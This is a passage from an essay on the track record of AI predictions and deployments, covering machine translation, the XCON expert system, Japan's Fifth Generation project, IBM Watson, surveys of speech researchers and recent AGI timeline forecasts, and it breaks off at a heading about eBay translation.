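American government support largely disappeared for about twenty years, but some users with limited needs still used machine translation. Systran, whose founder Peter Toma had worked on the Georgetown project, supplied the US Air Force from 1970 and the European Commission from 1976. In Canada, a system called Météo began translating weather forecasts from English into French in 1977. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence, so Météo's everyday work was restricted in much the same way as a demonstration.

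To translate general text, researchers had to stop writing rules by hand. IBM's translation program used the same formula as its speech recogniser, with a French sentence in place of the sound recording, and learned from documents that people had already translated. It used counts from those translations to determine which meaning of a word usually went with which neighbouring words, so nobody had to attach codes to words.

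Google opened a free statistical translation service in 2006 and began moving it to neural networks in 2016. The new system represented the whole sentence as numbers and produced the translation piece by piece, so a word could affect the translation of a distant one. Google reported that this cut errors by about 60 per cent on average in the language pairs it tested. By then the service was translating more than 100 billion words a day, compared with about 100,000 for the Air Force system of 1964.

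By 2002, free websites were giving readers the gist of foreign documents, about forty years later than Dostert had forecast. Machine translation had failed after 1954 because its inputs had been specially chosen, and the failure ended when programs could learn from unselected text. Paid translation and related services bring in tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, less than 0.1 per cent of world output. As with speech recognition, revenue understates the benefit, but economists have measured an effect on online trade.

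### How XCON configured computers

Promises about expert systems were more modest. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original predictions in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products rather than human-level intelligence. Fortune magazine warned in 1984 that the jobs where such systems would improve on human experts were "very specialized and very few".

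Digital Equipment let customers choose the parts of their computers, and a typical system had about 90 components. Somebody had to check that every order was complete and that the parts would fit together. Several attempts to write an ordinary program for this had failed. In December 1978 the company turned to Carnegie Mellon University, where John McDermott built a program called R1, later renamed XCON.

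R1 consisted of if-then rules. Three simplified ones show how it worked:

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller and connect the drive to it.
2. If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add an empty cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders one disk drive and a processor that fills its cabinet. Only rule 1 applies at first, so the program adds a controller. The controller has no slot and the cabinet is full, so rule 3 applies and the program adds a cabinet. The new cabinet has a free slot, so rule 2 places the controller there. No more rules apply, so the order is complete. At each step the program applies whichever rule fits the current state, and unlike a chess program, it rarely has to search through alternatives.

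Engineers could add a special case as a new rule, and when two rules applied, the program generally used the more specific one. Real rules were longer than these. McDermott's *The Formative Years* shows one for placing a circuit board that had eight conditions.

The prototype had 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task, and five months later it had about 750. In the autumn of 1979 six experts checked its work on the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and 10 were in details that the company's staff didn't normally work out. This was a far better test than the one in New York in 1954, because customers had written the orders without considering what the program could do. Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980.

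By 1986 the program was saving Digital about $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the saving at $25 million, with 80,000 orders processed at 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. Neither source explains how the saving was calculated. Even the lower figure is an excellent return on a program that had needed less than one person-year of work to reach its first formal test. But $40 million was only about half a per cent of Digital's revenue, and few other companies could have copied the success, because most computer makers sold standard systems with few options and didn't have Digital's problem.

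Keeping XCON's rules up to date was expensive because every new product brought new parts and exceptions, which could make existing rules wrong. By the end of the 1980s XCON had more than 10,000 rules, and engineers had to revise a large share of them each year.

### How many expert systems survived

Other companies followed Digital. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system in use. A person with a desktop computer could build a small system, so it didn't have to save much to pay for itself.

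Nobody measured the whole expert systems market well. In early 1990, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* relied largely on vendors' accounts of their own sales and called its method "less than scientific". Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, wrote that a predicted $4 billion market had turned out to be a tenth of that size. Part of that gap may come from how the market was defined, since a 1985 projection put the entire AI industry, including special computers and government contracts, at $4.2 billion in 1990, but expert systems alone at only $810 million.

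Surveys of published reports give conflicting impressions. Mingers and Adlam (1989) looked for expert systems in real use and found few. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found 440, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. The later survey had more years to draw on, and nearly all its papers dated from 1986 onwards. A count of published successes can't show how many systems lasted, because companies seldom publish papers about systems they have stopped using.

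Gill took an important subset of the commercial expert systems catalogued in 1987 and telephoned to find out what had happened to them by 1992. About a third were still thriving. Companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

Many expert systems were abandoned mainly for managerial reasons. Users didn't accept a system, its developers left, nobody managed the change from building it to maintaining it, or the company's priorities shifted. Gill found that failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain the short lives of many systems. A program that gave good advice and earned back its cost could therefore still be abandoned when the only person who understood its rules took another job.

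The study had no comparison group, such as a matching set of payroll or stock-control programs, and companies also replace a good deal of ordinary software within five years. The one-third survival rate is therefore better evidence about why systems ended than about whether expert systems were unusually fragile.

The technique outlived the industry. Banks and insurers still use rules to decide routine applications, tax programs apply them to returns, and manufacturers use product configurators that do much the same job as XCON. Few users would call these programs AI.

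### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, which it called the fifth generation. Engineers would design machines with many processors working in parallel and program them in logic, so that they could draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. The target was 100 million to a billion such inferences a second. Early plans also called for the machines to converse, understand images and translate languages.

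In response to the plan, American companies formed a research consortium and Britain restored AI funding it had cut in the 1970s, according to the textbook quoted by Muehlhauser. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, warned that excessive expectations could end in an "AI winter".

The Japanese project ran until the early 1990s and cost roughly $400 million. It built working parallel machines and reached about the lower end of its speed target, but it had no commercial success. In 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. By then ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap, and few companies wanted to rewrite their programs in an unfamiliar logic language for a special machine.

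Faster inference also didn't address what was holding expert systems back. XCON's engineers spent their time working out the rules and correcting them when products changed, and a machine that applied the rules a thousand times faster would not have reduced that work. The project did train a generation of Japanese computer scientists, but it did not produce the new kind of computer its sponsors had promised.

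### Watson on *Jeopardy!*

*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show in which contestants hear a clue and press a buzzer to answer, losing money if they are wrong. In February 2011 Watson played two of the show's most successful champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

Watson combined several methods to find an answer. It first analysed the clue to work out what kind of thing the answer should be, then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts for candidates, often a hundred or more. Separate programs scored each candidate against different kinds of evidence. A statistical formula, which IBM had fitted to thousands of old clues with known answers, combined the scores into a confidence level.

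In an invented example of the last step, the clue is "In 1867 this Swedish chemist patented dynamite", and the candidates are Alfred Nobel and Ascanio Sobrero, the Italian chemist who discovered nitroglycerine. Suppose the formula multiplies the type score by 2, the score for matching text by 3 and the date score by 1, then subtracts 4. It converts the total t into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−t).

| Candidate | Type | Matching text | Date | Total | Confidence |
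|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.7 | 85% |
| Sobrero | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −2.4 | 8% |

Watson would answer "Nobel" if its 85 per cent confidence was above its threshold for buzzing, which varied with the state of the game. Staying silent when confidence was too low was as important as finding answers. Watson made one famous mistake in a final round, where it had to respond. It answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", with five question marks to signal low confidence.

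Jeopardy! suited Watson's design. Almost every answer was a name or short phrase that had its own encyclopedia article. Watson received each clue as text, and the producers left out clues that used sound or pictures. It could also press the buzzer faster and more consistently than a person. Above all, clues from past games came with correct answers, so IBM's engineers could measure how each change affected Watson's accuracy.

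### Watson in hospitals

IBM made medicine Watson's most prominent business. Its chief executive, Virginia Rometty, told colleagues in 2013 that she wanted Watson to bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. The consultancy McKinsey, which The Wire says was influenced by IBM's claims, predicted that AI would make nurses 30 to 50 per cent more productive and save developed countries up to 2 per cent of GDP on health care. A saving that large would have shown up in national accounts, so McKinsey did predict a transformative effect.

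The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began working with IBM in 2012 on a Watson system to advise doctors treating leukaemia. A six-month contract worth $2.4 million grew through repeated extensions to about $39 million. University of Texas auditors later put the total cost at $62 million, including payments to the consultancy PwC. Doctors never used the system on patients outside pilot tests. The hospital had meanwhile moved to a new electronic record system, and nobody had connected Watson to it. The auditors examined contracts and spending and expressly gave no opinion on how well the software worked, so the audit is evidence of poor management and poor fit with the hospital's other systems, but not of bad medical advice.

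IBM developed Watson for Oncology with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from the system. Doctors in New York had trained it largely on invented patients and their own preferred treatments, using only a few hundred cases for some cancers. IBM defended the product and said it had made improvements in response to feedback.

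Hospitals tested Watson by counting how often it agreed with their own doctors. A study of breast cancer in India found agreement in 93 per cent of cases. In a South Korean study of colon cancer, Watson's top recommendation matched the doctors' choice in only 49 per cent of cases. Some of the difference came from local guidelines, insurance rules and the age of patients, none of which makes a treatment medically wrong. Agreement is also an odd measure of value, because a specialist learns little from a program that agrees with her. When Watson disagreed, she had no good reason to trust it, because no published trial had shown that patients did better when doctors followed its advice.

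Poor data caused much of this trouble, and more computing power could not have fixed it. IBM had trained Watson on thousands of old quiz clues with known answers, but there was no similar collection of cancer cases with known best treatments. The outcome of a patient's treatment may take years to appear, and nobody finds out what another treatment would have done. Medical records are also full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions.

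The Wire argues that successful technologies usually start in small, overlooked uses, as transistors did in hearing aids, and spread from there. Watson started with cancer, which is close to the hardest case in medicine. This argument is persuasive for Watson, but starting small doesn't guarantee that a technology will spread. XCON started with one computer model and never grew beyond configuring and selling Digital's own products.

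IBM also spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies. By early 2021 Watson Health reportedly had revenue of around $1 billion a year and no profit. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of Watson Health's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The sale included a database of insurance claims, a drug reference service and software for viewing medical scans. Customers had been paying for all three before IBM bought the companies that made them.

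## What surveys and scored forecasts show

Many well-known predictions about computing, including IBM's for Watson, came from people with a product to sell. Surveys that ask a whole field the same questions at fixed dates are less exposed to this problem. Speech researchers have one of the longest series of such surveys.

### Five surveys of speech researchers

Every six years from 1997 to 2021, Roger Moore surveyed people at a workshop on automatic speech recognition. He gave them statements about the future, for example that courts and parliaments transcribe their proceedings automatically, and asked in what year each would come true. They could also name a past year or answer "never". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compares the answers for the twelve statements that appeared in every survey. The table gives the median date for those statements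 and the number of years from the survey to that date.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Wait in years | Answers of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

The third survey took place twelve years after the first, but its median predicted date was eighteen years later than the first survey's. Moore (2011) concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that the future seemed "generally no nearer than it has been in the past".

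Forecasters can reasonably move their dates back when an invention hasn't appeared. If someone thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any given year, the chance that it hasn't appeared after n years is 0.95^n. This falls to one half after about 13.5 years, which is their median forecast. If it still hasn't appeared twelve years later and they still believe the 5 per cent figure, their median date moves back by twelve years. The speech researchers' date moved back by 18 years, six more than this, so they had also come to think that their field was advancing more slowly.

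The predicted wait fell by half after 2009. Only 21 people answered the last survey, so each accounts for almost 5 per cent of the answers, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. But the predicted wait had already fallen to ten years in the 2015 survey, which 61 people answered, so the new optimism doesn't depend on the last survey.

Respondents expected most new PCs to come with dictation long before they expected people to create most text by speaking. In 1997 the median respondent expected more than half of new PCs to include dictation by 2000. Microsoft built it into Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007, so that forecast was about seven years early. In 2003 Moore added Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people would create most text by speaking. The median answer that year was 2100, and in 2009 more than half of respondents said "never". By 2021 the median was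 2050, while the same group gave 2020 as the date for dictation on most new PCs.

*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) reports the reasons respondents gave for this gap in 2015. Many thought that speech technology could work well and still go unused, because other ways of operating a computer were faster or more private. One pointed out that people often can't speak their thoughts in clear sentences. In 1997 respondents had expected automatic airline booking by telephone to be normal by 2007. In 2015 the median predicted date was 2032, and 41 per cent said "never". This was because travellers were now booking on the web, and better speech recognition would not have brought them back to the telephone.

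On technical questions, the same researchers were often too cautious. In 2009 their median date for a machine as accurate as an average human transcriber was 2035, but Microsoft and IBM had nearly reached that level on recorded telephone conversations by 2017. Noisy rooms were still much harder, which may be why respondents in 2021 still said 2030. In 2003, 47 per cent thought most recognisers would always make some use of n-grams, and 41 per cent thought the same of hidden Markov models, but OpenAI's Whisper uses neither.

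Moore's first survey also shows that researchers' published opinions can differ from their private ones. The 1997 answers were so negative that the participants, worried about their funding agencies, agreed not to publish them, and the results did not appear until 2005. Meanwhile, market analysts were predicting billions of dollars in sales, and investors could not look up what speech researchers really expected. The market forecasts exaggerated what the researchers believed, and the researchers' silence made that easier.

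### Early predictions about general intelligence

No comparable series exists for artificial intelligence as a whole before the 2000s. Muehlhauser read the original texts of early predictions to test the idea that people have repeatedly overrated AI and that we should therefore discount current forecasts. He found one clear peak of excitement about human-level machines, from 1956 to 1973. The expert-systems boom of the 1980s was not a second peak, and a search for published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992 found only three. One period of error is too little evidence to establish how often experts overrate AI.

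The errors of that period were large. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. He expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "explosion" in science. In 1962 he dated the explosion to 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years his date moved sixteen years later, an even faster shift than in the speech researchers' forecasts.

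Marvin Minsky, who died in 2016, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he made a bolder forecast, that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

A third quotation is probably false. In 1970 Life magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher the reporter had visited, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled having expected a wait of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record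 of him endorsing that range before 1981. Critics should cite Minsky's 1967 forecast instead of the Life quotation, since it is enough to show that he was too optimistic.

Herbert Simon, whose chess forecast was three decades early, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually quote only this sentence, but Simon added that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning the jobs where machines outdid them by the smallest margin. He expected these to include work in rough and changing surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

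Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or finish two repairs in an hour, and a person can process ten invoices or finish one repair. The machine is better at both. But in the time it takes to do one repair, the machine could process 50 invoices, while the person could process only ten, so the firm gets more done if the person does the repairs. This reasoning assumes machine time is scarce. If the firm can rent a second machine for less than the person's wage, it no longer needs the person.

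Simon's sentence was badly wrong about machines, since no computer of 1980 came close to doing what he predicted. He was much more accurate about employment, because repair work and personal services did turn out to be hard to automate. He had predicted a large technical change with a moderate economic effect, but the sentence on its own makes him seem to have predicted the end of work.

The most prominent predictions were also not typical. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The first group was wrong by 1992. The second group's period ended in 2022, when the best systems still couldn't do much of what an ordinary adult can. Nothing has contradicted the third group,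 which was the largest. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason to write down their views.

Claude Shannon was more careful than most forecasters. At a panel in 1961, he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. Modern neural networks fit that description closely, although they run on conventional chips. In 1963 he added that, barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain, he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells "within the next decade or two", and he was right about that too. He gave no date for success, so nobody can score his forecast as early or late.

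### Counting and scoring dated forecasts

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in predictions of human-level AI. Of 95 predictions with usable dates, more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whether that was 1960 or 2010. A date in that range is soon enough to attract interest, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die.

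Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as amateurs'. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. People still repeat the finding as proof that experts know nothing about the subject.

The contents of any such collection depend on who compiled it. Muehlhauser examined a later version with 65 forecasts and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by futurists who mostly knew each other from mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors belonged to some of the same circles, so the cluster at 15 to 25 years is good evidence about those circles but weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

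Technology forecasts have a mixed record, and those about computing are not the worst. In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel score the list, and it counted fewer than half as correct and on time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. The price of computer components followed a steady trend, which the forecasters could extend. Kurzweil relied on the same trend but did less well, because he predicted people's habits as well as machines. Armstrong asked volunteers to score Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, and they rated as true or mostly true somewhat under half of those for 2009 and about a quarter of those for 2019.

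### Forecasts that put AI too late

Recent forecasts about AI have often been too low rather than too high. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in prediction contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then.

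The superforecasters and specialists forecast when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Language models also did better than expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

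A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 2.3 per cent for the olympiad scores (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and one of 8.6 per cent scores 0.84. Someone who said 50 per cent out of ignorance would have scored 0.25.

Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. One surprise doesn't prove poor calibration, because events with a true probability of 2.3 per cent should still happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but the same improvement in language models caused all of them, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

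Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. A likely reason is that a laboratory can raise a test score by training a better model, while cheap hydrogen needs factories, power supplies and customers. If so, the error depends on how much has to change outside the laboratory before the forecast comes true, as it did with dictation.

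Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where such rules do well. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these short-term questions had no relation to people's views about long-term dangers, so we can't use the results to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

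Forecasts made this year already show the same problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how many hours the task would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when a new survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the rise expected for the year had appeared in 18 days. Some of that progress had been made earlier but not yet published by METR, so the jump overstates how fast models improved in those weeks, but not how far off the experts were.

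Forecasters who expected very fast progress have made mistakes too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described machines taking over AI research during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. They were grading their own work, but the result went against them. In November 2026 the group concluded that it had underestimated progress, after reading an estimate that AI was already making AI research 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance.

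*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tracks how individuals revised their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone in the sample who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast would already include the change. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people react too slowly to news, while the reversals of 2025 and 2026 suggest that they also react strongly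 to the most recent models.

### Do people now underrate capability and overrate economic effect?

The two kinds of error may mean that people expect too little from the machines and too much from their effect on the economy. The speech surveys support this best, because the same researchers answered both kinds of question. They predicted that advances in accuracy and methods would come later than they did, and that telephone booking and voice control at home would come sooner. Alvy Ray Smith's forecast of a digital leading actor also fits, because the technical part came true early and the film lost money.

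In other cases, the forecasts being compared came from different people. Independent panels underestimated the olympiad result, while banks, consultants and the seller made the inflated economic forecasts about voice shopping and Watson. The predictions about driverless cars and radiology that later led to disappointment also came from people close to the technology. Sellers may exaggerate and outsiders may be cautious, whatever the subject.

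A better comparison would ask one group about both capability and economic adoption. Surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones, but told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved thirteen years closer between two surveys a year apart, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The review attributes the 69-year gap between the milestones to the need for economic deployment as well as capability, which the survey instructions contradict. The two questions differed mainly in asking about "tasks" or "occupations", so much of the gap is probably an effect of wording.

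*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper of March 2026, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public directly about national output. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5 per cent. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent over the medium run. After ten years, the difference would leave output about 5 per cent higher, a valuable gain but far short of a second industrial revolution. The survey forecasts could as easily be too low as too high, and nobody can check them until at least 2030.

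Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made an even sharper distinction. They expected "stunning advancements in AI" over twenty years but gave only a 0.4 per cent chance that it would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They reached that number by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004.

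The first four cover suitable algorithms, fast learning, running costs below $25 an hour, and good, cheap robots. The fifth is a vast expansion of chip and power production. The rest are the chances of avoiding delays caused by regulation, caution prompted by AI, war, pandemics or depression.

A long product of probabilities is very sensitive to its inputs. If all ten were 0.8, the answer would be about 11 per cent, roughly 27 times their estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that this method nearly always gives low odds, and say they allowed for how success at one step changes the odds of the others. Their result is also less of an economic forecast than it seems, because the first four steps alone bring the probability down to 2.3 per cent, and those steps concern what machines can do and how much they cost to run.

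There is fairly good evidence that independent forecasters have recently underrated AI's capabilities. The evidence that people overrate its economic effect comes almost entirely from older products, because the main economic forecasts about current systems are for dates still in the future.

### The spread of forecasts in 2026

The spring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. News reports tend to leave out that these dates assume AGI arrives before 2100. When the chance that it doesn't is included,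 the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039.

The same experts thought AI could matter without reaching that standard. On average, they gave a 70 per cent chance that its effect on society by 2040 would be at least comparable to electricity's, including a 35 per cent chance of changes on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. These forecasts will be difficult to score because the comparisons leave a lot to judgement.

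In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gave far earlier dates. They all thought 2027 would probably bring AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This standard is higher than the panel's, so different definitions can't explain the gap of about two decades.

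The group's main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. On a proportional scale, that makes AI's contribution 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4. Several of the group's simpler methods, which extend recent trends, point to late 2027 or 2028. The panel answered before METR made its estimate and had just underestimated the answer to a much easier question about task length, so its dates are probably too late, though 2027 could still be wrong.

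People inside the industry also expect much more of AI than the general public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 39 per cent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Staff see new models early, and many write software, which AI does unusually well. They also chose to work at an AI company and have a financial interest in its success.

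Even within Anthropic, people disagree about AI's effect on the economy. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market. The headline is overstated, because almost four years of Amodei's forecast period remained.

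The October study also fed each person's answers about tasks into an economic model. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the median results for American growth in 2030 as 5.4 per cent from the public's answers and 17.1 per cent from the staff's. An economy growing at 17.1 per cent a year doubles in less than four and a half years. Nobody in the survey forecast these growth rates themselves. In the March working paper, members of the public who were asked directly for a growth rate gave a median of 2.5 per cent, less than half the model's figure. Either people expect obstacles that the model leaves out, or they haven't worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy.

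## What controlled and natural experiments show

A demonstration shows that a machine can do a task. Whether anyone gains by using it depends on how people already do the task and how much work they still have to do, such as checking the machine's output. Researchers can measure the gain by assigning the tool to people at random, or by using a natural experiment, in which a company or government introduces the tool to some people and not others for its own reasons.

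### Dictation against typing

Experiments on whether dictation is faster than typing gave opposite results in 1999 and 2016. In 1999, Karat and colleagues tested 24 people on three commercial dictation programs of the kind that Dragon and IBM had just launched. Participants copied passages from novels and composed replies to prompts, by speech and with a keyboard and mouse. In 2016, Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues had 48 university students copy short phrases on an iPhone for *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*. The speeds below are in words per minute and account for time spent fixing errors.

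| Study and task | Speech | Typing |
|---|---|---|
| Karat and colleagues, copying on a desktop computer | 13.6 | 32.5 |
| Karat and colleagues, composing on a desktop computer | 7.8 | 19.0 |
| Ruan and colleagues, copying English on a phone | 153 | 52 |
| Ruan and colleagues, copying Mandarin on a phone | 123 | 43 |

People usually dictate at 150 words a minute or more, so Karat's participants lost about nine-tenths of that speed, mostly to corrections. When they corrected a mistake by voice, the program sometimes misrecognized the correction, and they had to correct that too. In his Air Force thesis, *Implementation of Speech Recognition Software for Text Processing*, Abell (1999) timed drafting and correction separately. Users produced first drafts faster by speech, but the drafts contained more errors and took longer to proofread and fix. He concluded that the software was unlikely to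 raise productivity enough to justify its cost. In *Speech Error Correction*, Larson and Mowatt (2003) wrote that users still spent much more time correcting errors than dictating new text.

By 2016, correcting dictated text took much less time. Each student in Ruan's study copied 50 phrases by speech and 50 on the phone's keyboard, in their native language. Before corrections, the English speakers dictated 179 words a minute with an error rate of 4.4 per cent, and corrections reduced the speed by about 15 per cent. In Mandarin, where the recogniser made more than twice as many errors, corrections reduced it by a third. Students could fix mistakes on the touchscreen instead of speaking again, and most preferred to. The finished English text had slightly more errors with speech (0.55 per cent) than with the keyboard (0.35 per cent).

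These were ideal conditions, and Ruan and colleagues describe their speeds as an upper bound. The room was quiet, the phrases averaged about 28 characters and had no punctuation, and nobody had to think of what to say. Baidu owned the recogniser and employed two of the five researchers when they planned the study, including Andrew Ng, who had made the optimistic forecast about voice search.

Speech overtook typing mostly because recognition improved, rather than because phones are awkward to type on. Ruan's students typed faster on their phones than Karat's participants did on desktop keyboards. The two typing speeds aren't strictly comparable, because the samples and texts differed.

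Speech recognition saves less time when people compose sentences than when they copy them. In *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription*, Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020) asked 28 people to make up a short sentence about three pictures and, on a later day, to copy sentences. Speech took 45 per cent less time than typing for copying but only 29 per cent less for composing. When composing, people waited 11 seconds before speaking and 5 seconds before typing, because speakers have to plan the whole sentence first, while typists can plan as they go. Entering the sentence then took 8 seconds by speech and 24 by typing.

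Including the remaining pauses, an average sentence took 20.8 seconds by speech and 29.2 by typing on a phone. With the same planning time, someone using a full-size keyboard would therefore have matched the speed of speech by typing a little over one and a half times as fast as the participants did on a phone. Many office workers can type that fast, which helps explain why they still type instead of dictating.

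Measuring speed also misses some of what users value. Koester (2004), in *Usage, performance, and satisfaction outcomes for experienced users of automatic speech recognition*, studied 24 people with physical disabilities who had used dictation for at least six months. Eighteen of them could also enter text without speech, and on average they were no faster with speech. Among those who had a choice, about half used speech for a quarter or less of their computer tasks. They valued it most for reducing pain and fatigue in their arms and hands.

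### Better translation on eBay

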